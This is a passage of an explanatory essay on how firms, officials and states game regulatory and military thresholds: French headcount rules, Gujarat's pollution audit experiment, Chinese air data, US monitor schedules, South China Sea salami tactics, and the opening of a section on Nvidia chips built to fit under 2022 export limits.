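In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used the same tax records and found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. In an appendix, they respond to the challenge by arguing that the social security data on hours are flawed, because up to 18 percent of the values are imputed and agency workers are missing. This is a fair criticism of the full-time equivalent figures, but it does not explain why the spike also vanishes from the rebuilt headcount, which uses no data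 on hours and, by the tax form's definition, excludes agency workers.

Their other, stronger argument is that the estimated cost comes mainly from comparing firms well below the threshold with firms well above it, so it hardly matters whether firms reporting 49 employees are telling the truth. Aghion and colleagues add that letting firms in the model cheat, at the risk of a fine, changes only the meaning of the fixed cost, which is small. They also point out that the plotted line for larger firms shifts down in the social security data too, although Garicano and colleagues found that shift less clear there than in the tax data. So the reply does not show that the spike at 49 is real, and the argument depends on whether firms far from the threshold are smaller or fewer than they would be without it.

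### Effects away from the line

Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for such an effect in social security data from 2015 to 2022. They too found no cluster of firms just below 50 employees. When they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales, leaving out firms with 30 to 70 employees, they found an average of about 4,370 more firms than expected between 30 and 49. If all of these had reached 50 employees, France would have had 15 percent more firms of at least that size in 2018.

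Growth rates also suggest a threshold effect. Of firms with 46 to 49 employees in 2015, 39 percent reached 50 within three years, while 48 percent of those with 56 to 59 reached 60. Mikayelyan and colleagues call the effect modest and warn that the threshold may not be the cause, since firm sizes might not follow a straight line even without it.

British data show a similar slowdown, with better evidence of its cause. UK firms must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their turnover passes a threshold, which the government has changed several times. Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, used those changes to separate the effect of the rule from that of firm size. Annual turnover growth, which averages 7 percent, falls by up to 2 percentage points near the threshold and remains slow just above it. Growth in costs slows too, which suggests that firms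 are doing less business rather than hiding sales.

In an earlier version of the research, the slowdown began about £20,000 below the VAT threshold, according to *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?* from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation. Owners can stay under the threshold by, for example, turning down work or having customers buy the materials themselves.

An ordinary before-and-after comparison can miss effects like these, as it did with the Finnish payroll tax threshold, which left 18 percent fewer firms above it. Suppose 80 firms above a line have 100 workers each, and 20 firms held back below it have 40 each. The government abolishes the line, the 20 firms cross, and all 100 firms hire ten more workers. The average above the old line falls from 100 to 98, even though every firm grew. Jysmä and colleagues corrected for firms that switch sides in this way and estimated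 that the threshold had lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent at the firms it affected, whereas the standard comparison showed almost no effect.

Misreporting is an unlikely explanation in Finland. Jysmä and colleagues found the same pattern in accounts that outside auditors had checked, and found no sign that firms had split themselves up. But the Finnish threshold triggered a tax that firms could not easily escape, whereas many French firms with over 50 employees seem to ignore the duties that apply to them. The Finnish result makes a long-range effect in France more plausible, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that effect.

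### Five years over the line

The French government used the higher estimates of the thresholds' cost to justify softening them, while economists were still debating that cost. The PACTE law of May 2019, in force since January 2020, grouped most thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. A firm now counts as having crossed a threshold only after reaching it for five consecutive calendar years, according to the text quoted in Soulier Avocats' *Loi Pacte quelles implications en droit du travail*. Before the law, a firm had to share profits if it had 50 or more employees for six months in one financial year.

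The law also bases most duties on a headcount taken from social security filings, which is independent and much harder to falsify than a box on a tax form. But the rules for works councils and union delegates still use the Labor Code's own count, so the five-year delay does not cover them.

A delay makes sense for a firm that crosses the threshold during a busy spell. Askenazy and colleagues suggest such spells are one reason for under-reporting. But the delay also creates a new way to avoid the duties. A firm that spends one full calendar year below the threshold is exempt, even if it already had the duties, until it completes another five consecutive years above it. It could employ 60 people for four years, 49 in the fifth and 60 again in the sixth without having to share profits under the rule. Apprentices and interns do not count toward the total, which makes such a dip easier to arrange.

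Mikayelyan and colleagues found no effect of the law on firm sizes up to 2022. Firms near 50 employees did grow faster after 2020, but so did firms far from that size, probably because the job market was strong. The spike just below 50 employees in tax returns has been shrinking. In 2017, 38 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49, and in 2022 the figure was 52. The law may have made managers less anxious about the threshold, but the change began before it passed. Since 2018 the social security agency has also sent firms its own count of their staff, which may have led them to declare more accurate figures.

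Firms could also grow without crossing the line by splitting their workforce among subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines, or using more interns and apprentices, but the data showed none of these to be more common near 50 employees. Splitting does not always keep a firm below the threshold, because a court or an agreement can declare several companies a single "economic and social unit" and add up their employees. The data did not allow a test of subcontracting, which earlier research found French manufacturers had used to avoid thresholds between 1984 and 2003.

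These figures are too early to show whether firms exploit the reset. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would complete its five years only at the end of 2024, so it had no reason to dip below the line by 2022. Meanwhile, its employees could go five years without the profit sharing that the old rules would have given them. Unions and employers' groups have both asked for a detailed review of how the five-year rule has affected profit sharing, and an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, repeated their request.

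## Pollution readings just under the legal limit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors' readings of factory pollution clustered just below the legal limit, much as French firms' reported headcounts clustered at 49. French firms could understate their headcount on a tax form because nobody checked it. Outside auditors did check the Gujarat factories' pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

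The audits grew out of a 1995 lawsuit in which farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), an account by 3ie, which helped fund later research on the audits. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke.

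The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work. But the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Because plants could shop around, a reputation for leniency brought auditors work.

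### Four changes to the auditor's job

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that were subject to this kind of audit. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
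- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same place in the plant. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

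Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings on unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues did not pass these readings to the board or use them to set anyone's pay. They could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

The legal limit for dust and soot from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of that limit and only 7 percent above it. The repeat readings showed 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

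Accurate readings can cluster just below a limit if plants clean up just enough to comply, or if the state set the limit at a level most plants already meet. In either case, the repeat readings should have clustered there too. They also included more very low values than the audits did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring, even at clean plants.

Plants knew the dates of their audits, so some may have run their filters that day and switched them off afterward. An honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than an unannounced visitor. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to have brought so many plants to just under the limit.

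### More honest readings, and cleaner water

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. But auditors still reported 39 percent of dust readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Their readings at plants under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

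About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured the plants' emissions. Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a reduction of 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were real because the plants had a record of violations.

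The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, from 57 percent under the old rules to 60 percent under the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had made the cuts in pollution because they were the most likely to face serious punishment. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. The threshold for serious punishment was thus far above the legal limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up, even if their readings were accurate.

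### Which changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants, too few to test the changes separately.

There is some evidence on the effect of pay for accuracy because it started a year after the other changes. When it began, at the start of 2010, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the other plants. But nobody randomized the timing, so something else that changed for the plants under the new rules at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped, because audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent recheck that the firms had not expected there.

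The argument that the parts depend on each other rests mainly on economic reasoning. Without rechecks, auditors could take a higher fee and still not measure anything. If plants chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business, even with some rechecks. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This is plausible, but a regulator with a tight budget still would not know which parts it could safely drop.

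Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. The benefit figure relies on uncertain values for the damage pollution does, and the cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### What Gujarat kept

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. The leadership of Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, and the High Court did so in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can choose who audits which plant. As of 2019, however, the board had not introduced on-site rechecks, according to 3ie, so the warning about collusion remained untested there. Officials examined the auditors' reports instead, which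 makes it hard to catch an auditor who invents a plausible number.

The scheme is therefore weaker than the one in the experiment, and the 80 percent fall in false reports may not be repeated statewide. A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still try to bribe the one it gets. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether readings still cluster below the limit. *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022), a report by India's national auditor (CAG), found that the environmental information was not public.

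Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model but did not adopt it. They had no body of auditors to assign, and plants there continued to certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued environmental audit rules that assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal analysis from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

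Gujarat has also tried a market for emission permits, which puts a price on every unit of pollution and so leaves plants no threshold to stay just below. In Surat, 344 factories have devices that send the board live readings of their particulate emissions, and half of them, chosen at random, entered the market. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with the rest. Since both groups had the devices, the cut came from the market rather than better measurement.

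### Chinese cities and the blue sky day

Chinese cities reported their own air pollution data. The government called a day a "blue sky day" if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, a study of 37 large cities, reports that a city needed at least 80 percent blue sky days from 2003, and at least 85 percent from 2007, to qualify for a national environmental award. The index also counted in local governments' performance evaluations, so officials had good reason to prefer a reading of 100 to one of 101.

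Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for a break at that cutoff in cities' daily pollution reports from 2001 to 2010. Weather and traffic change pollution gradually, so a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cutoff suggests that someone altered the readings. Ghanem and Zhang found such a break in about half the cities' reports of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across. Suspicious readings tended to occur on days when tampering was hardest to detect. The study of 37 cities also found a break at the cutoff.

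Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this test has no second measurement for comparison. A city could in principle create a break honestly by closing factories whenever the index approached 100, but it could hardly control the wind well enough to land just below the line so often. The test also misses an official who changes a reading of 130 to 80. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* that manipulation around the cutoff produced between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue sky days Beijing reported each year.

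### American monitors that ran every sixth day

Even an accurate reading can mislead if polluters know when it will be taken. Under the U.S. Clean Air Act, states must write a plan for any area that fails a national air quality standard, and the plan can impose costly controls on industry. Some monitors for fine particles run only every third or sixth day because a technician has to collect the filter by hand. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish the sampling dates on its website.

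Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air around monitors that run every sixth day on the days they were on and the days they were off. This schedule rotates through every day of the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain a gap. From 2001 to 2013, the air was on average 1.6 percent dirtier when the monitors were off, according to the summary in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). The gap was over 7 percent when a county's recent pollution was close to the standard and almost zero when its air had been good. After an agency permanently shut down a monitor, the gap there disappeared.

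This is strong evidence of avoidance, because the gap appeared where a bad reading would be expensive and disappeared when the readings stopped. Zou also found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The largest gaps tended to occur in areas with mining and wood product manufacturing, according to the American Economic Association. This may be because a sawmill can move a day's production more easily than a power station can.

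The Inspector General's own analysis of 2014 to 2020 found that the air around monitors that ran every third day was about 9 percent dirtier on days they were off. The air was significantly worse on off days at 151 of the 423 sites that did not run daily, compared with 22 of 609 daily sites. This evidence is weaker than Zou's because the analysis did not remove days with wildfires, and its result for monitors that ran every sixth day, which were the focus of Zou's study, was inconclusive. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

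Under Gujarat's new rules, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, but they still knew the date of every visit except the repeat visits. Even an honest auditor who arrives on a known date may see the plant at its cleanest. Together, the studies support preventing anyone with a stake in the result from deciding who measures, who pays, and when the measurement takes place. The evidence for hiding the dates is less direct, since none of these studies compared a secret schedule with a public one.

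In December 2024 the EPA stopped publishing the monitoring schedule and began sending it only to those who need it. State and local agencies still receive it, although they have their own reasons to avoid failing a standard and may be coordinating the pollution cuts on monitored days. They can also leave gaps in the data, because they generally have to submit only 75 percent of scheduled readings. An EPA analysis of data from 2002 to 2018 found no general tendency to miss the worst days, but at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites, readings were missing more often on high-pollution days.

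Daily monitoring leaves no unmonitored days for plants to predict, and the share of fine-particle sites that run less than daily fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. But a plant that can see a monitor's readings may still evade it. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings below the standard.

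## Territory taken in steps too small to start a war

In the cases so far, a government set the threshold and could recheck a reading or punish a scheme. Nobody has that power over states. When one state takes another's territory in small steps, the threshold is the point at which the other state, or an ally, will fight.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling suggests that a child invented salami tactics. A parent tells the child not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and puts only his feet in. If the parent allows this, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he starts wading, at first no deeper and later a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps walking back and forth. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim too far out.

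A parent's rule against going in the water fails because there is no obvious place to enforce it between wet feet and swimming. Schelling argues that military commitments erode in the same way when no sharp line separates minor acts from major ones. Every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't apply, since no country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A challenger can start with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and gradually enlarge it. It can also test the threshold by sending a patrol across the border. If the patrol meets resistance, the challenger can call the crossing a mistake, and if nobody objects, it can send more patrols and treat the first as a precedent.

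The tactic can also fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realizing that the United States would accept only so much.

### The cost of giving up one slice at a time

As before, ten slices of territory are worth 10 each to the country that holds them, and the country would lose 60 by going to war. The war would save the territory it still held but would not win back what it had already lost.

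If the country knew that its rival wanted everything, it should fight at the first slice, losing 60 in the war to save 100. Fighting would still be worthwhile at the second, third and fourth slices, when 90, 80 and 70 are at stake. At the fifth slice the country would lose 60 to save 60, and from the sixth it would do better to give up the rest. A defender that waits until it is sure of its rival's aims may therefore find that it would lose more by fighting than by giving up what is left.

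In practice the defender has to guess whether the rival will continue. Suppose each success has a 50 percent chance of leading to an attempt at the next slice. The expected loss from never resisting is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20. Conceding is then the better choice, even though it could end in the loss of everything. If the chance is 90 percent, the expected loss is about 65, and war is the smaller loss. With a chance of *p*, the expected loss over ten slices is 10(1 − *p*¹⁰)/(1 − *p*), which passes 60 when *p* is about 0.88.

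This treats *p* as fixed, but a concession can raise it. A state that takes a reef can build a harbor there, which makes the next reef easier to reach. Suppose each reef is worth 10 to the rival. It would lose 12 in taking the first, but a harbor there would reduce the loss in taking the second to 6. Taking only the first reef would leave the rival 2 worse off, but taking both would leave it 2 better off. If giving up the first reef raises the chance of each further step from 50 to 90 percent, the defender's loss from conceding rises from 20 to about 65, and fighting becomes the better choice.

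The harbor may also raise the defender's cost of fighting later. If each concession adds 10 to that cost, war is worthwhile only at the first two slices. By the third, the defender would bear a cost of 80 to save 80.

Concessions also change what the rival expects. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then attacking in full force when the Soviets reach for Texas. He suggests the Soviets would have grounds to complain, because the Americans had practically told them they could have Texas too.

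### When small steps are attractive

In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass defines the term as the repeated use of limited *faits accomplis*, changes made without the other side's consent that it must then accept or undo. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from *compellence*, a threat meant to make someone act. A country can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel a withdrawal it has to take action and keep it up until the other side moves. Once a rival has occupied a reef, deterrence there has failed, and the defender is left with the harder job of compelling it to leave.

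Maass builds a game-theory model in which one state decides whether to make a change and its rival decides whether to retaliate. The model gives five conditions that make salami tactics more attractive, and he finds all of them in the American takeover of Spanish Florida between 1810 and 1819:

- Retaliation would cost the rival a lot. Spain was losing its American colonies to rebels and could not risk a war with the United States.
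- The rival would struggle to reverse the change. In the spring of 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except one.
- The step itself is cheap. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the area.
- The state can calm its rival's fear of further losses. Madison and his successor, James Monroe, blamed adventurers and disobedient officers, and their negotiators offered Spain a firm border farther west.
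- The state expects the first gain to lead to others. Madison told his agents to begin in West Florida and then move on to East Florida.

Maass chose Florida partly because it involved limited steps with the prospect of more, so the case shows how the conditions can work together, but not how often states in the same position leave their neighbors alone. His model also covers a state that expects punishment but goes ahead anyway because the gain is large and hard to undo. He uses this to explain Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when sanctions were almost certain.

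How the defender draws its line also matters. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest in which one side sets red lines, or limits it threatens to defend by force, and the other looks for gray areas in them. In his data on all land grabs since 1918, two-thirds targeted a geographical gray area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' main territories or an ambiguous stretch of border. Altman argues that such gaps let a state gain territory without provoking a war. But both countries may sincerely believe they own a place whose ownership is unclear, so some of these states may have been pressing a claim rather than looking for a gap.

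Acts, like places, can be ambiguous. One of Altman's case studies is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western half of the city. Schelling explains why a blockade can so easily avoid crossing a red line. An invasion is a sudden act that requires a response, but cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. The blockading side does nothing terrible at any single moment, and the people under blockade have to decide what happens next.

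### Scarborough Shoal and the new islands

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, including reefs and waters that the Philippines, Vietnam and others also claim. In 2016 an international tribunal in The Hague ruled that the claim had no legal basis, but China has not dropped it. The Philippines is much weaker than China, but it has had a defense treaty with the United States since 1951, so Chinese ships risk a fight with American forces if they are too aggressive.

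The mutual defense treaty between the United States and the Philippines commits each country to act if the other comes under "armed attack" in the Pacific. Under Article V, this includes attacks on either country's home territory, on Pacific islands under its jurisdiction, and on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific (United Nations, 1953). The article lists targets but does not specify how violent an act must be, so it is unclear whether firing a water cannon at a Philippine government ship counts as an armed attack, even though the ship is a listed target.

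China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a triangle of reefs and rocks west of the main Philippine island of Luzon, without reaching that threshold. In April 2012 the Philippine navy tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese government ships intervened. During the standoff, Philippine foreign secretary Albert del Rosario tried to answer doubts about American support by quoting the mutual defense treaty's stated aim that no potential aggressor should imagine that either country stood alone (*Statement of Secretary del Rosario regarding the Philippines-U.S. Mutual Defense Treaty*, 2012). The Philippine ships left in June, and China has controlled access to the shoal ever since. Neither side had fired on the other, so the Philippines had no armed attack to report to its ally.

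Over the next few years, China piled sand onto reefs it already held in the Spratly Islands, farther south, and turned them into bases. CIMSEC's *China's South China Sea Strategy*, an article on a maritime security website, says China controlled seven features there. At each step, according to the article, other countries had to either escalate and risk open conflict or stand down and let China's claim grow. The article concludes that nothing was really going to stop the work. The island building closely fits Maass's conditions, because China took no reef from anyone by dredging and no other country could remove an island without attacking it.

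### Supplies for a stranded warship

The Philippines has also used a fait accompli. In May 1999 it ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on Second Thomas Shoal in the Spratlys, and it still keeps troops on board. China, which calls the shoal Ren'ai Jiao, says Manila repeatedly promised to tow the ship away, according to *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

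An assault on the *Sierra Madre* would be an attack on Philippine armed forces, which the treaty plainly covers. Chinese ships have instead pressured the boats that supply it, as in Schelling's blockade. The two governments have a provisional arrangement that lets supplies through, but they disagree about what it means. Manila says it does not need permission, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply* (2026).

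On July 20, 2026, Chinese and Philippine personnel clashed near the shoal with oars and batons. Philippine officials said one Filipino sailor suffered a head injury, and each government accused the other of starting the clash (Holmberg, 2026, *China, Philippines clash ahead of ASEAN meeting*). On September 25, the Philippine Coast Guard said Chinese vessels had blocked a delivery. No vessels collided and nobody was hurt (AsiaOne, 2026, *Philippines accuses China of obstructing resupply mission in South China Sea*). China had not blocked such a mission for about two years (Venzon, 2026, *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024*). The Philippine Coast Guard also said a Chinese coast guard ship rammed a Philippine boat near another shoal that month, but China blamed the Philippines for the collision.

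The next delivery got through on October 21. A Chinese coast guard spokesman announced that it had taken place "with approval from the Chinese side" and that his service had monitored it throughout. The troops got their food, so the Philippines had little reason to escalate. But if Manila does not challenge such statements, China can later point to a record of deliveries that it permitted to support its claim to be in charge of the shoal.

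### More ships at Scarborough

In September 2025 China approved a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal. A week later its coast guard fired water cannons at Philippine ships nearby, Arab News reported. In *Occupational Risk?*, a study for a Washington think tank's Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, Sato (2026) used ship-tracking data to add up the days each Chinese coast guard ship spent at the shoal. The total was 516 ship-days in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026.

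China also placed two buoys at the shoal in October 2025. On May 25, 2026, a floating platform 6 meters square appeared in the lagoon. The Philippines protested, and Chinese officials eventually described the platform as a temporary research facility. The platform was gone by June 17, but the buoys remained. Sato points out that none of this crossed the traditional red lines of building a permanent structure or reclaiming land. Manila still has reason to worry about small objects. China has a long history of expanding from buoys and instruments, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal*.

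*China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* (Zheng, 2026) describes an encounter in June between Chinese warships and a Philippine frigate. In July, Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannons at two Philippine fisheries vessels near the shoal. One also came within 7 meters of a Philippine government vessel, according to a report carried by the American broadcaster WHIO. Even so, the conflict-monitoring group ACLED wrote in 2026 that all sides had largely refrained from the actual use of force, a sign that even outside observers set the bar for "force" quite high after years of water cannons and collisions.

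By December the confrontations had moved closer to the main Philippine islands. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) notes that earlier clashes were over shoals and reefs farther out. A Chinese research ship had been working since about November 26 off Ilocos Norte, a province in northwestern Luzon. It was inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a country controls resources and research. On December 5 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at a large Philippine patrol vessel that had come to document the work. China said that the research ship was in Chinese waters and that the Philippine vessel had threatened its work.

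*U.S. Urges China to Halt Unauthorized Maritime Research in Philippine Waters* (Oliquino, 2026) reports that the American ambassador called the Chinese ship's conduct a "clear threat" to safety at sea and urged China to stop the research. The protest was strong, but a threat to safety at sea does not oblige the United States to act under the treaty.

### A plan or a run of opportunities

Listed in this order, the events look like one long campaign. Chellaney (2013), writing in *The Washington Times*, called China a "skillful salami-slicer" that disguises offense as defense. But the sequence might look much the same if Chinese officials had no overall plan and took opportunities as they arose.

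The label "salami tactics" makes it easy to assume a plan. Good Authority's *Salami tactics in the East China Sea* notes that people often associate the term with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But claimants other than China also make physical changes in the South China Sea. Vietnam has turned South Reef, which used to be underwater at high tide, into more than 60 hectares of land, most of it over about two years, according to CIL's *South China Sea News No. 145* (2025). Chinese officials describe many of their moves as responses to Philippine provocation, and they may believe this.

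Maass's definition covers opportunism as well as planning, because an early success can create chances that nobody foresaw. The losses add up either way, but the difference matters when a defender estimates *p*, the chance of another step. A government that sees a master plan will put *p* close to 1, which makes war look better than a concession. Maass lists several reasons why leaders tend to overestimate a rival's ambitions, including a habit of blaming hostile intent for acts that circumstances would explain. Mistaking opportunism for a plan could therefore lead a country into an unnecessary war.

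Preparations made before there was any occasion to use them would be good evidence of a plan, while steps taken only after a rival's move would suggest opportunism. Chinese patrols at Scarborough Shoal have more than tripled since 2024, and the increase is too steady and expensive to be accidental. This shows a deliberate policy at that shoal, but not that Chinese leaders had already decided in 2012 what they would do off Ilocos Norte in 2026.

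### Clear lines and vague ones

The Philippines and the United States have tried to clarify when their mutual defense treaty applies. For years it was uncertain what the United States would have to do if China attacked a Philippine ship in disputed waters, as FPRI's *America and the Philippines Update Defense Guidelines* (2023) explains. In May 2023 the two governments confirmed that the treaty applies anywhere in the South China Sea and covers their coast guards, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S.-Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023). They still did not define an armed attack, as RANE's *Clarified U.S. Defense Commitments Rock the Boat in the South China Sea* (2023) points out, so it remains unclear what China would have to do to a Philippine ship to trigger the treaty.

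A definition would have drawbacks. If the allies announced that ramming counted and water cannons did not, Chinese captains would know they could use water cannons freely. One collision could then force the United States to choose between fighting and breaking its word.

A defender may be vague on purpose, hoping that uncertainty will deter small challenges, as regulators do when they keep a threshold uncertain. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island just off mainland China that Taiwan's government held, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Taiwan itself. Schelling accepts that uncertainty often invites small challenges, but he thinks it can also deter them if the defender is known for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. He compares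 this to placing an occasional booby trap at random.

The other side may guess wrong about what will trigger a response. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold. Allies would also find it hard to rely on a random response. The Philippines, for example, would not know which of its ships the United States would defend.

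### Trip-wires, matching responses and publicity

A defender can instead place forces where an opponent can't advance further without running into them. Schelling's example of such a trip-wire is the Western garrison in West Berlin, whose purpose nobody could misunderstand. The *Sierra Madre*, the Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal, serves a similar purpose with far fewer troops. The Philippines still has that outpost after 27 years, whereas it lost control of Scarborough Shoal, where it had no outpost, in about two months. Two shoals are thin evidence, and China may simply have wanted Scarborough more. A trip-wire also protects only the place where it stands, and its troops must be resupplied.

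Small responses let a country avoid choosing between war and giving way. If it can recover a slice worth 10 with losses of 8, it should do so every time, without having to guess what its rival will want next. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told France that its army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and France withdrew. But the French army depended completely on those supplies, and the Philippines has no comparable leverage over China.

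The Philippines can send more ships, but China can send even more. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Philippine patrols near Scarborough rose from 30 to 43 ship-days a month, while Chinese patrols rose from 90 to 156. Diplomatic protests take fewer resources, and the floating platform disappeared after one protest, but China said the platform was temporary, so it might have gone anyway.

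The Philippines also publicizes encounters at sea. Benjamin Blandin, a maritime security expert quoted in Naval News' *Philippines Challenges Chinese Forces at Scarborough Shoal*, sees these public reports as part of Manila's more assertive approach. Publicity undermines Maass's fourth condition, because a rival that has watched twenty videos is harder to reassure than one that has heard of a single incident. Publicity hasn't stopped the Chinese patrols from growing, although they might have grown faster without it.

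Video also makes it harder to pass off a probe as an accident. This helps a defender who wants to prove a pattern, but Schelling notes that the pretense lets a challenger who meets resistance back down without admitting it. A Chinese captain may therefore find it harder to turn around once the ship has been on the evening news in Manila.

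## AI chips designed to fit under export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, could look up the limits in the US government's official journal, whereas Chinese captains in the South China Sea have to guess what would make the United States intervene. By early November Chinese server makers were offering a new Nvidia chip that stayed under the limits. Nvidia openly said that it did, so there is no need to infer the reason for the design from a cluster in the data.

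### Two limits that a chip had to reach together

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, set two limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license for export to China only if it reached both limits, and the bureau would normally refuse that license.

One limit was on processing, which the bureau measured by multiplying the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. It set this limit at 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results, so they spend more time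 waiting if the links between them are slow.

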